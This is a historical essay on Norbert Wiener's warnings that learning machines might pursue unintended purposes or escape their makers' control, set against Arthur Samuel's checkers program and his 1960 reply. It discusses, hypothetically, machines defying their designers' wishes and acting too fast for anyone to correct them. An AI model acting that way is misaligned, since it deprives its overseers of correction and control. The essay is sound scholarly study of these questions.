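# Norbert Wiener's warnings about the purpose put into the machine, and Arthur Samuel's reply

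## Wiener, Samuel and the program that learned checkers

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who, from 1948 until his death, warned that automatic machines may carry out the purpose people give them rather than the one they had in mind, and may do so too fast for anyone to step in. One of his main examples was the kind of checkers program written by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, which learned to play the game. Samuel replied in the journal *Science* in 1960, arguing that a machine has no intentions except its programmer's. Researchers today would call this a dispute about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want or ought to want of them. Both men's claims depend on what the checkers program did, so this section first describes how it worked.

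Wiener took his doctorate at Harvard at nineteen and joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1919, where he became professor of mathematics. During the Second World War he worked on anti-aircraft fire. A gun has to point at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives, so Wiener developed a mathematical theory of prediction. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, the philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum traces cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, to this gun work. Wiener named the field and set it out in *Cybernetics* (1948), then wrote a popular sequel, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), and returned to the subject in *God and Golem* (1964). After the war he refused all further military work, which led many colleagues to treat him as an eccentric, as Steve Heims recounts in his introduction to a 1989 reprint of *The Human Use of Human Beings*.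 He also resigned from the National Academy of Sciences because he feared that membership would compromise his independence.

The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, the use of information about the results of an action to correct the next one. A gunner who watches where his shells burst and shifts his aim is using feedback. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, describes a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and the nerves that drive them may be sound. The patient still cannot stand up, because he gets no information from his body about its position.

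Samuel wrote his first checkers program in 1952 for the IBM 701, finished a version that learned in 1955, and showed it on television in 1956. He worked on machine learning mostly in his spare time. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, published in IBM's research journal, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer can learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program. By 1967 he had moved to Stanford.

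Samuel chose checkers over chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on the learning. He also wanted an activity with a definite goal and at least one intermediate measure for which he already knew which direction meant progress. In checkers the goal is to leave the opponent unable to move, and the obvious intermediate measure is the count of pieces on each side.

### How the program chose a move

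No computer can play checkers by working out every possible game. Samuel estimated that this would mean considering perhaps 10<sup>40</sup> moves, which would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries at three moves per billionth of a second. His program instead looked a few moves ahead and estimated how good the resulting boards were.

The program began by listing every legal move, then every reply to each of those, and so on. Samuel measured the depth of this search in plies, each being one move by one side. In the opening, without learning, the program always searched at least three plies deep. It went further when a capture had just taken place, when another was due, or when one side could offer an exchange, because rating a board halfway through an exchange of pieces would give a badly misleading answer. At twenty plies it stopped whatever the position, because the memory was full. Samuel usually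 limited the program to about thirty seconds a move.

The program then rated each board at the end of the search with what Samuel called a scoring polynomial, a weighted sum of board features:

*S* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub>

Each *x* measures one side's lead over the other in some feature, such as the number of moves open to it, and each *w* is that feature's weight. This sum is the program's scoring function. Samuel left the end of the game, when one side cannot move, out of the sum and had the program test for it separately.

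The program worked backwards from the end boards, assuming that it would always pick the highest score available on its own turns and that its opponent would always pick the lowest. Aiming for the highest-scoring board would be a mistake, because reaching it would require the opponent's cooperation. Suppose the opponent's replies to move A lead to boards worth +7 and −10, and the replies to move B lead to boards worth +3 and +2. The program gives A the value −10 and B the value +2, and plays B. The value that the starting board receives in this way is called its backed-up score, and both of Samuel's learning methods depend on it.

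### How the program learned

Samuel called the simpler method rote learning. The program stored each board it met in play, along with the board's backed-up score. Suppose the search always stops three plies ahead, and one of the boards where it stops is already stored. That board's score came from searching three plies further, so the program has in effect looked six plies ahead along that line, and it stores the new board with a six-ply score.

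Samuel found that this failed without what he called a sense of direction. Two kings against one is a won position almost wherever the pieces stand. Once the file held all the variations, every move led to a "win", and the scores did not favour the move that would finish the game. He therefore shrank each score slightly for every ply it was carried back, so that a near win outscored a distant one and, when the program was losing, the move that delayed defeat longest scored best. With some 53,000 boards on file, the program played a very good opening and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a rather better-than-average novice and estimated that a significantly better middle game would need a file at least twenty times the size.

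His other method, learning by generalisation, changed the scoring function instead of keeping a file of boards. Samuel had the program act as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta received Alpha's scoring function for the next game. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark. After three black marks (the usual setting), the program reduced Alpha's largest weight to zero, on the assumption that Alpha was on the wrong track.

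Samuel needed a signal for adjusting the scoring function after each move, but his only measure of a position was that same function. He noticed that a score matters less the further ahead the program searches, so a rating backed up from several moves ahead is more trustworthy than a direct rating of the current board. Alpha therefore saved its direct rating of each board, made its move, waited for the opponent's reply, searched ahead from the new board, and compared the backed-up score with the saved one. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the earlier board had been better than its rating, so the features that had raised the rating should get more weight and those that had lowered it less. If delta was negative, the reverse held.

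The program did not change the weights by this amount directly. For each feature it kept a running correlation *C* between the sign of that feature's contribution and the sign of delta, and after each move it revised the figure:

*C*<sub>new</sub> = *C*<sub>old</sub> + (±1 − *C*<sub>old</sub>) / *N*

The program used +1 when the two signs agreed and −1 when they differed. *N* began at 16 and rose in steps to 256, so that no single move could change an established feature's correlation much. The feature with the largest correlation then received a set maximum weight, and the others received smaller weights in powers of two. The leading weight was twice another feature's if the leading correlation was between one and two times as large, and four times if it was between two and three times as large.

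In an invented example with three features, the pieces are level, the program has one more move available than its opponent (mobility +1), and the opponent has two more men in the centre (centre control −2). The weights are 20 for pieces, 2 for mobility and 4 for centre control, so the program rates the board at 20 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6. It moves, the opponent replies, and the search from the new board returns +2. Delta is therefore +8, so the position was a good deal better than its rating. Mobility had pushed the rating up, in agreement with delta, and centre control had pushed it down.

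| Feature | Value on the board | Weight before | Correlation before | Correlation after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece advantage | 0 | 20 | not used | not used | 20 |
| Mobility | +1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 4 |
| Centre control | −2 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 2 |

With the new weights the old board scores 4 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = 0, which is closer to the +2 that the search had found. The two features trade places after a single move only because their correlations started so close together. The program arrived at the new weights by comparing its earlier estimate with its later one, without anyone telling it that mobility matters more than the centre.

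This is feedback in Wiener's sense, and it could become unstable. After each change of weights, the program had to rescore the current board before saving the score for the next comparison. Otherwise it would compare scores from two different scoring functions. In the early experiments Samuel neglected this step, and the weights oscillated. He compared this to the instability that long delays cause in the feedback loop of an electrical circuit.

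### What the program could change, and what Samuel fixed

The program could change most of its scoring function. It chose sixteen features at a time from a list of 38 and set the weight of each, including whether the feature counted for or against a position. After every move, it gave a mark to the feature with the lowest correlation. A feature that received eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top of that list replaced it. In a first test of 28 games, Samuel started the program with sixteen arbitrary features of equal weight, and it discarded 29 different features.

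The program computed piece advantage separately, and the learning procedure never changed that term. Samuel set its sign, and also decided that a king counts for one and a half ordinary men and that trading pieces is good for the side that is ahead and bad for the side that is behind. He called this term "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If the sign were reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, in which a player tries to lose his pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them.

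Samuel also wrote the list of 38 features. Many were loosely related to the ideas of expert players, but he had found a few more or less by accident, and these had nothing to do with ordinary checkers lore. He wanted the program to invent its own features but had found no satisfactory way to make it do so. Eight years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he still listed this inability first among the program's defects and reported no progress.

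The abstract of the 1959 paper therefore slightly understates what the program was given. Samuel wrote that it started with only the rules of the game, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features whose signs and weights were unknown. Unless the "sense of direction" includes piece advantage, this description omits the most important term, whose sign and weight were known from the start.

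The fixed term was also meant to keep the program from learning a useless scoring function. The rule for changing weights required only that each rating agree with the rating a little later in the game. It did not reward winning or give special value to the final position. As Samuel pointed out, a scoring function that assigned every board the same number would satisfy the rule perfectly but be of no use. He hoped that a large, fixed weight on piece advantage would steer the program away from such functions. This made them less likely but did not rule them out, since the adjustable weights could in principle cancel the fixed one. Winning affected the learning only between games, when the result decided whether Beta took over Alpha's scoring function.

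In long sessions of self-play the program sometimes got worse. Samuel thought it had become trapped. He pictured learning as a climb towards the highest point of a landscape with many lesser peaks, where a climber who only ever goes up can get stuck on one of them. His remedy was to cut the largest weight to zero, and he could also restore an earlier state by hand. Another possible explanation is that the ratings had come to agree with one another while losing their connection with who wins. Cutting the weight would have helped in that case too, so its success does not show which explanation is right.

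### How well it played

Samuel wrote that the program needed "8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time" to learn to outplay its author. The next year, Wiener wrote that IBM's checkers machines showed a marked superiority over their programmer after 10 to 20 hours. The difference matters little, but Samuel's figure is preferable because he ran the experiments.

Beating Samuel was also a weak test, since he admitted in 1967 that the programmer "is not a very good checker player". Fairly good amateurs found the generalising program tricky but beatable. It played a surprisingly good middle game and a poor opening and ending, roughly the reverse of the rote learner. It also learned faster, but its play soon levelled off at a standard set by the quality of the list of features Samuel had given it.

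Later versions searched much deeper, mainly because they skipped branches that could not affect the choice of move, and they combined the features in more elaborate ways than a weighted sum. But in 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against the program by mail, though the program drew one hurried game played in person. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* blames Samuel's work for a false belief that checkers was "solved", after which researchers turned to chess and largely left checkers alone for more than 25 years.

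Wiener's description of the machines is accurate on some points but loose about how they learned. He noted that they were clumsy in the endgame and gave a sensible reason, that they followed the same strategy throughout although an almost empty board calls for manoeuvre more than attack. He also described a machine that stops from time to time, goes over the record of past games, and works out which weighting of its factors best distinguishes the won games from the lost ones. Samuel's generalising program instead revised its weights after every move, using the difference between two of its own scores, and the result of the game played a part only afterwards. Wiener's account therefore makes the learned weights seem much more closely tied to winning than they were.

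### The dates of the exchange

Samuel's paper appeared in July 1959. On 27 December Wiener lectured at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago, before its Committee on Science in the Promotion of Human Welfare. *Science*, the association's journal, published an adapted version on 6 May 1960 as "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", and Samuel's reply on 16 September 1960.

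## Wiener's warnings from 1948 to 1954

### The automatic factory

In the introduction to *Cybernetics* (1948), dated November 1947, Wiener warned more about jobs and power than about the purposes of machines. He argued that a fast computer could act as the central nervous system of an automatic factory. Photoelectric cells and thermometers could supply its input, its output could drive motors, and gauges could measure what the motors had done so that the computer could correct its next command. He thought engineers could build a factory without workers as soon as someone put as much effort into it as governments had put into wartime radar.

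Wiener compared such machines to slaves. They would do the work without the cruelty of slavery, but anyone who competed with them for a job would have to accept a slave's conditions. The steam shovel had already devalued manual labour, since no wage that an American labourer could live on was low enough to compete with it. The new machines would likewise devalue the brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as skilled carpenters had survived the first industrial revolution, but the average person would have nothing left to sell that was worth buying.

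Wiener did not know whether it would be good for humanity to hand its menial work to machines. He was sure that the question should not be left to the market and judged by the money saved, and he wanted a society based on values other than buying and selling. He took his case to the labour unions and got a sympathetic hearing from one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, an American union federation, but it went no further. He found that union officials knew a great deal about wages and shop disputes but were unprepared for the larger political and technical questions.

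The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged Wiener to devote much of his energy to applying cybernetics to society. He doubted that this would help, because statistics are useful when they cover a long run under steady conditions, and social conditions change. For example, it makes little sense to combine steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process. The same doubt underlies the introduction's bleak ending. Wiener saw only "a very slight hope" in the view, held by some, that a better understanding of man and society would outweigh what cybernetics was adding to the concentration of power, which he thought always ends up with the most unscrupulous. He also thought scientists could not suppress the work, because the most irresponsible engineers would then take it over. They could explain it to the public and keep their own research to subjects far from war,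 such as physiology. Time's reviewer, in *In Man's Image*, took this as a warning and wrote that Wiener repeatedly "stops in a cold sweat and looks a few years ahead".

In this account the machines work exactly as their owners intend. Wiener was afraid of what the owners intended.

### The unprinted essay of 1949

A different fear appears in an essay that Wiener wrote for the *New York Times* the following year. Markoff (2013), *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots*, tells its history. Lester Markel, the paper's Sunday editor, invited Wiener to describe the coming machine age, disliked the draft and asked for another. After Wiener sent one, an editor wrote in August that it had lost some of his best material, and asked for the old draft again so that the paper could combine the two. Wiener, by then in Mexico, replied that getting it out of his office in Massachusetts would have annoyed several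 people, and he abandoned the piece. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar working on the philosopher Karl Popper, found a draft in the archives of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in December 2012, and the *Times* printed long excerpts in May 2013. The archive's scan of Wiener (1949), *The Machine Age*, has eight pages and is labelled "version 3", although Markoff mentions only two drafts.

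Much of the essay explains to newspaper readers what a computer is. Wiener began with sums on paper, where a person follows memorised rules, and went on to the abacus, the desk calculator and the electronic computer. The desk calculator applies rules that the user of an abacus has to remember, and the electronic computer adds only speed and more complicated internal connections. He then wrote that the limits of such machines are the limits of people's understanding of what they want to attain and how to attain it. Anything people can do "in a clear and intelligible way", they can do by machine, so a great deal depends on what they tell the machine to attain.

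Near the end he concluded that machines will do whatever people ask of them, "and not what we ought to ask them to do". He illustrated this with "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's story of a father who has three wishes. The father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. He then wishes for his son's return, the son comes back as a ghost, and the father uses the last wish to send him away.

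Wiener explained the tale by human folly. People whose power matches their will, he wrote, are more likely to use it stupidly than intelligently. But wanting money is not stupid. The father's mistake was that his wish did not rule out ways of getting money that he would have refused. He had not thought of them, and a much cleverer man might not have either. Better judgement about what to want would not have protected him, so the story supports a stronger warning than the one Wiener drew from it.

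Wiener also warned in the essay about machines that learn, a danger that does not depend on how a request is worded. He called a machine's instructions its "taping". By learning, he meant that designers could let the machine's own performance and signals from outside rewrite this taping. Every degree of independence people give such a machine, he wrote, is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". He added that the genie will not willingly go back into the bottle, and that people have no reason to expect genies to be well disposed to them. He did not explain how learning would lead to defiance.

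Freethink's popular account, *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, attributes to this 1949 essay a warning that automatic weapons might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. That warning comes from Wiener's 1960 essay in *Science*, and the 1949 excerpts that Markoff printed contain nothing like it. The date matters because the warning describes a machine that pursues a score, while in the 1949 excerpts Wiener makes the point only through the fable.

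### The two editions of *The Human Use of Human Beings*

Wiener published the fables in *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950 and revised the book in 1954. Steve Heims, who compares the two editions in his introduction to the reprint, found the earlier one blunter and more political. In 1950 Wiener protested against the "inhuman use of human beings" and attacked organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, an ideal he ascribed to "many Fascists, Strong Men in Business, and Government". In the 1954 preface he gave the book a different theme, the effect of Willard Gibbs's statistical physics on modern life. Heims judged that several chapters stayed essentially the same, but the revision toned down some of the sharper remarks.

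Heims connects the change with the political climate. In 1954 the American government held the hearings that labeled the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer a security risk, and a publisher may have preferred a book that said less about capitalists misusing technology. Wiener was also busy with a lecture tour of India and his autobiography. Mark Stahlman, who calls Wiener his godfather, gives a much darker reason in *cybernetics and the Internet*, which he posted as Newmedia (2006). He describes the two editions as "practically different books" and believes Wiener had decided it was too late, because humanity had already surrendered to the machines.

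The revised text does not support this. Wiener wrote there that he felt less "thoroughly pessimistic" than in 1950, because at two large meetings with business managers he had found many who understood the social dangers. Stahlman may know of private doubts, but he quotes none. But in 1954 Wiener still called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour and predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He also put America's McCarthys side by side with Russia's Berias. He expected the new machines to come into their own in ten to twenty years, or in less than five if there was another great war. Time's *Come the Revolution* reports that he explained the wartime case to the Society for the Advancement of Management at a dinner in Manhattan. The armed services would take the men, machines would take over their jobs, and the machines,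 being cheaper, would stay after the war.

### What a chess machine may learn

Wiener comes closest to the modern problem in the tenth chapter of the revised book. He begins with a much simpler machine, a three-wheeled cart that Henry Singleton built at the suggestion of Wiener and his MIT colleague Jerome Wiesner. The cart had two photoelectric cells, one facing left and one facing right. The difference between their readings passed through an amplifier and turned the front wheel, so that the cart steered towards the brighter side. Reversing the output made it steer away from the light. Its builders called it the Moth in the first case and the Bedbug in the second. If they turned the amplifier up too far, the cart swung from side to side in ever wider arcs, much as the hand of a patient with a certain kind of tremor does when he reaches for a glass.

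Wiener describes this as a machine with a "simple fixed built-in purpose". So he uses "purpose" to mean the result towards which a machine's feedback steers it. A cart can have a purpose in this sense without wanting anything. This definition matters for his later dispute with Samuel, who argued about intentions.

After discussing the cart and some aids for the deaf, Wiener turned to machines with "very sinister possibilities". He was amused to count the chess player among them. A machine that merely plays legal chess is easy to build, but one that plays perfectly is out of reach because there are too many combinations. A machine between these extremes would look two moves ahead and use a simple rating method to pick the best resulting position. Claude Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had proposed a better one. It would consider control of the board and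 how well the pieces protect one another, and it would search further when a position was unsettled, as Samuel's checkers program later did. Wiener accepted Shannon's guess that such a machine might reach a high amateur level and possibly a master's. He expected its play to be stiff, rather dull and safer than a person's.

An even better machine would record every game it had played and search those records for something useful. Wiener thought it was too early for a chess machine that learned, but that the time was probably not far off. Samuel finished his learning checkers program in 1955, a year after the revised edition came out. Wiener expected the quality of a learning machine to depend heavily on its opponents, and thought badly chosen ones could spoil it, as the wrong riders spoil a horse.

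He then distinguishes two ways a designer can shape what the machine does, which he calls preferences and constraints. A preference gives the machine a statistical leaning towards some kind of behaviour but leaves other behaviour possible. A constraint fixes a feature of its behaviour permanently. If a chess machine can learn and its designer has not built in the rules of chess as constraints, it may turn, "without notice", into a machine that does a totally different task. If the rules are constraints, the machine can still learn tactics and policies, but it will go on playing chess.

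Samuel's program fits the distinction fairly well. The legal moves and the fixed term for piece advantage were constraints, and the other weights were open to learning. But the program shows that Wiener's chess example is incomplete. Fixing the rules guarantees that the machine plays legal chess, but not that it plays to win. A player of give-away checkers also makes only legal moves while trying to lose. A designer therefore has to fix the aim too, but Wiener does not mention the aim at this point in the chapter.

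Shannon had suggested that the chess machine might be the first step towards a machine that would evaluate military situations and choose the best move. "Let no man think that he is talking lightly," Wiener comments. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had recently worked out the theory of games, the mathematics of choosing a strategy against opponents who also choose well, and their book had impressed officials in Washington. Wiener thought the military use was imminent.

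### The machine for governing

The most ambitious proposal in the chapter comes from Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. He imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing, that would gather information on production, markets and opinion, combine it with the average psychology of human beings, and work out how a situation would most probably develop. Dubarle saw no obstacle in principle, since the devices that predicted an aircraft's path already worked with probabilities, and one could treat politics as a game in von Neumann's sense, though with very many players and incomplete rules.

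In that game the state would be the best-informed player at every level. It could beat any other player by offering a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation. It would need no violence, because the choice would follow from the game itself.

Dubarle thought such a machine was some way off. It would have to handle a great volume of information, and its predictions would be unstable because the rules of human affairs change as people react to each result. His example was the Gallup Poll, which had wrongly predicted that year's American presidential election. He thought the game could be steady only if the mass of players were ignorant, so that a skilled player could exploit them and perhaps paralyse their consciousness, or if they had enough goodwill to hand their decisions to a few privileged players. He foresaw a world state next to which the all-powerful sovereign of Hobbes's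 *Leviathan* was "nothing but a pleasant joke". He advised the cyberneticists to recruit some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

Wiener feared that a person or group would use the machine to strengthen their hold on everyone else, or that politicians would govern by techniques as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He thought the great powers were already doing something like this without any single machine, since planners on both sides of the Cold War applied mechanical methods to policymaking. The machine itself would not seize control of humanity, he wrote, because it was "far too crude and imperfect" to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent, purposive behaviour.

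He also argues that people are safe "so far" because the machine cannot yet allow for the many ways people may behave, and could dominate only a society in which the differences among individuals had almost vanished. But both of Dubarle's conditions would make people easier to predict, and a government could bring about either one. Dubarle's argument is less reassuring than Wiener's, because a state that wanted its machine to work would have a motive to reduce the variety that protects its citizens.

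### The monkey's paw and the genie

Wiener ends the chapter by asking who decides what machines are for. He observes that Americans were proud of their "know-how" but short of what he calls "know-what", the ability to determine what one's purposes should be. He tells of a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano. Within a week or two it was clear that he cared little for the music but was very interested in the mechanism.

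Wiener feared that people with know-how and no know-what would accept a machine's decisions because the machine was so skilful, without asking on what principles it decided. He then returned to the fables from the unprinted essay, which he would use again in 1960, and this time used them to distinguish two types of game-playing machine, the type of the monkey's paw and the type of the bottled genie.

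Wiener calls a decision-making machine that cannot learn "completely literal-minded". It is like the monkey's paw, which grants the father his hundred pounds without regard for his son. Wiener says people must not let such a machine decide their conduct unless they have first examined the laws of its action and know that the principles it follows are acceptable to them. A machine that can learn, and make decisions based on what it has learned, is like the genie. He warns that nothing obliges it to decide as people would have, or even in a way they would find acceptable.

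These dangers call for different precautions. The laws of a machine that cannot learn stay the same, so someone can examine them before the machine is used. This may be very hard, since the father in the story could have studied his wish for a long time without thinking of the factory, but it is the right kind of safeguard. It is not enough for a machine that learns, because the machine's policy may change after an inspector approves it. Wiener names no remedy for this case, and he does not connect it to the distinction he drew eight pages earlier between preference and constraint. That distinction would supply part of a remedy, because whatever a designer has fixed as a constraint can still be inspected however much the machine learns.

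A single machine can also present both dangers. Wiener says that a machine without the power of learning must be literal-minded, but this does not rule out a machine that learns and is also literal-minded. Samuel's program would have been such a machine if he had mistakenly set it to play give-away checkers.

Wiener holds people responsible for the outcome whichever kind of machine they use. Someone who throws his responsibility onto a machine, he says, will find it coming back "seated on the whirlwind". He extends the point to organisations such as bureaus, armies, corporations and large laboratories, which use people as "cogs and levers and rods". He says a monkey's paw of skin and bone is as deadly as one of steel. He had worried about owners and managers in 1947, and he now sees trouble in the questions people put to an organisation as well as in the motives of those who run it.

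### The 1953 paper

Just before the revised edition appeared, Wiener published a short paper, *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1953), in which he was untroubled. Samuel (1981) quotes it at some length in comments he wrote for P. R. Masani, the editor of Wiener's collected works, and he much preferred it to what Wiener wrote later. In the paper Wiener places the machine at a "much lower level of organization and complexity" than the human organism. Its dangers are "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not those of "an independent will and purpose". He sees no reason why the age of the machine should not be one of great prosperity and culture, if people put themselves before their means of production.

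Wiener says much the same in the revised book, where he writes that the danger to society comes from "what man makes of" the machine. This view is harder to reconcile with the genie. One could argue that a machine may defy its users' wishes without having a will of its own, and that the people who built it and relied on it are still to blame. On that reading the genie, like the monkey's paw, represents a human shortcoming. But the father's mistake is in the wording of his wish, whereas people who let a machine learn may have given it instructions with no mistake in them.

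The reassurance in the 1953 paper also depended on the machines of the time being simple. Wiener considered them far less complex than the human organism, which left him free to change his mind if they became more complex or if somebody built one that learned well.

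## The argument of Wiener's 1960 essay

Samuel's checkers program was a machine that learned well, and Wiener relied on it heavily when he lectured in Chicago in December 1959. The essay he published from the lecture, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", takes up only four pages of *Science*. Wiener moves in it between checkers, naval history and fairy tales, and he does not always say what he wants an example to prove. Put in order, his argument has five steps:

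1. People think a machine is safe because nothing comes out of it that its makers did not put in. They are wrong to draw comfort from this.
2. Machines that learn form policies their makers did not foresee.
3. People may be able to understand any machine in principle and still understand it too late.
4. To correct a machine, people need information as well as the power to change its course.
5. So where people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, the purpose they put into it must be the one they really want.

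### The comfort Wiener rejects

Wiener begins with what he calls the attitude of the man in the street, who holds that machines cannot be original. People often conclude from this that a machine made by human beings must always remain subject to them, and that they can step in at any time and change its policy. On these grounds many had laughed off Samuel Butler, the English novelist who suggested in the 1860s that machines might one day take control of mankind. Wiener grants that the machines of Butler's time were much less dangerous, since they supplied only power. By 1960 machines also did some thinking and communicating, and he wanted to reject the popular attitude "in its entirety".

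He treats this attitude as a single belief, but a person could accept one part of it without the other. Even if the man in the street is right that machines do only what their makers put into them, a machine may act before anyone can stop it, so Wiener's warning about speed would still hold. Wiener comes close to granting the point about originality, because he allows that people may in principle be unable to build a machine whose behaviour they could never understand. He nevertheless spends much of the essay arguing that machines do invent things, because his thesis is that they can go beyond some of their designers' limitations and become both effective and dangerous by doing so.

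### Why real players do not play von Neumann's game

Wiener takes his evidence from machines that play games. Before describing them, he sets aside John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of games, in which a player chooses each move by assuming that both sides will play as well as possible to the end. This works in ticktacktoe, where each player can survey every possibility. Wiener objects that in checkers or chess nobody can carry out the calculation, and that even a player who could might be choosing the wrong policy, because the opponent cannot carry it out.

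Wiener gives the example of Admiral Nelson, who knew that the continental navies had much less experience at sea than the British and so took risks that would have been foolish against an equal. If Nelson had assumed that the enemy would always find the best strategy, he would have committed himself to a long, indecisive and possibly losing fight. Napoleon likewise used what he knew about the rigid thinking of Wurmser, who commanded the Austrians against him in Italy.

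In an invented example, an admiral can attack boldly or fight cautiously. The table illustrates the difference by giving his gain in each case.

| | Enemy finds the best reply | Enemy replies badly |
|---|---|---|
| Bold attack | −5 | +10 |
| Cautious fight | 0 | +1 |

If he assumes a perfect enemy, he compares −5 with 0 and fights cautiously. If he instead puts the probability of the enemy's best reply at *p*, the bold attack is worth −5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) on average and the cautious fight is worth 1 − *p*, so he should attack boldly whenever *p* is below about 0.64. To estimate *p* he has to know how this enemy has fought before, which is why Wiener thinks a realistic theory of games must account for experience.

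Wiener adds that game-playing machines do not work by von Neumann's theory. This is only partly true of Samuel's program, which assumed a perfect opponent, as the theory does, but only for the few moves it looked ahead. Samuel's experiments still lend Wiener some support. In the first series of tests, bad play by the opponent frequently misled the program. Presumably, when an opponent blundered, the position turned out better than the program had rated it, and the program credited whatever features had been in its favour. Samuel then made the program learn less when a position turned out better than rated than when it turned out worse.

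Checkers now has the kind of complete theory that Wiener said it lacked. According to a reader's note on an online copy of Wiener's essay, researchers solved the game in 2007 and found that both sides can guarantee a draw. Wiener had in mind something closer to a theory of how to beat a weak opponent, which this result doesn't provide.

### Levels of policy

Wiener describes several levels of decision for a chess player who wants to learn from experience, each requiring the study of a much longer past than the level below. The lowest is tactics, the choice of moves within one game. Above it is strategy, and above that are the general considerations that should decide the strategy. For these the player studies many games, including games between strangers, to see which policies have won. He must also decide how far back to look, because chess theory develops and old games become poor evidence.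 A shrewd theorist may even judge that a fashionable policy is nearly worn out and return to an older one, to be ready when his opponents change theirs.

Wiener compares these levels with the logical types of the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell sorted classes into a hierarchy of classes of things, classes of classes, and so on, and treated statements about all the types at once as meaningless. He did this to avoid paradoxes such as the barber who shaves all those people, and only those, who do not shave themselves, a description that leads to a contradiction whether or not the barber shaves himself. Wiener concludes that it is equally futile to look for a policy that is best at every level at once.

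The comparison is loose, because Russell's puzzle ends in a contradiction, while a chess player who asks how he chose his way of choosing a strategy only reaches another question, which he can leave unanswered. But the levels are useful for describing how much a designer has handed over to a machine. At the lowest level, the designer gives fixed numerical weights to features such as pieces gained and mobility, and the machine plays whatever legal move scores highest. An opponent soon finds its play rigid. Claude Shannon had roughly this kind of chess machine in mind when he wrote in Scientific American in February 1950 that it might well defeat its designer. The designer could easily change the program to weaken its play, and the machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. The man in the street is right to feel safe with Shannon's machine, since the designer wrote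 its policy and can rewrite it.

At the next level the machine uses past games to find a better weighting and then plays with it, so a trick that once beat it may stop working. The designer now writes the rule for changing the weights instead of the weights themselves. Samuel did this, although he still controlled the list of features and the fixed term for piece advantage. Wiener says engineers had built very successful machines with a rigid policy and were beginning to build machines whose policy improves with learning. He sees no foreseeable limit to the levels machines might reach. He expects the brain to remain better at some level for a long time, but this level may keep moving upwards. In 1954 he had found some safety in how crude machines were, but in 1960 he treats the brain's advantage as something machines can reduce.

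### What the checkers machine proves

Wiener says that checkers machines that learn "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. He admits that the factors they can consider may be rigidly fixed, but insists that they show originality in their tactics and even in how they weight their strategy. As evidence, he cites their victories over their programmer and the testimony of people who had played against them.

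Samuel's own records are better evidence. During the first 28 test games, at least twenty different features held the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed, so the program counted against a player what it had earlier counted in his favour. The feature with the largest weight changed at least fourteen times in the first seven games and at least four times in the last seven. Samuel found the learning surprisingly fast but "quite erratic and none too stable". He could not have written down beforehand the policy the program would arrive at.

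People may still be able to inspect and change a policy that nobody foresaw. Samuel's program printed its twelve leading features and their correlations at frequent intervals, he could restore it to an earlier state by hand, and the worst it could do was lose a game of checkers. He had lost *completely* effective control, as Wiener says, but he still had plenty of control. To show that a machine that surprises its maker can also be dangerous, Wiener needs the steps of his argument about time and information.

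### How well the machines really played

Wiener overestimated how well machines played chess. He wrote that learning machines played a fair amateur game, and later in the essay that chess machines could "most certainly" play a respectable one. Some of his friends in the field expected a machine to play master chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make that prediction himself because he was no expert. A reader's note on the essay puts the first program of master strength about 23 years after it, within the range his friends predicted.

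Wiener seems to have been wrong to include chess among the achievements of learning machines. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) describes three chess programs of the time and does not say that any of them learned from its games. A Los Alamos program played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board in 1956 and beat a weak player. A year later, Alex Bernstein's program for an IBM computer played two passable amateur games on a full board. A program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Newell, Shaw and Simon later rated all three programs as mediocre.

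Dreyfus objected to a different claim by Wiener. In a 1959 talk to the New York University Institute of Philosophy, Wiener said that chess machines could answer the moves of a master game with the correct textbook moves until some point in the middle game. Dreyfus suspected that Wiener had been encouraged by a report that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program was good in the opening, although they had not finished debugging it.

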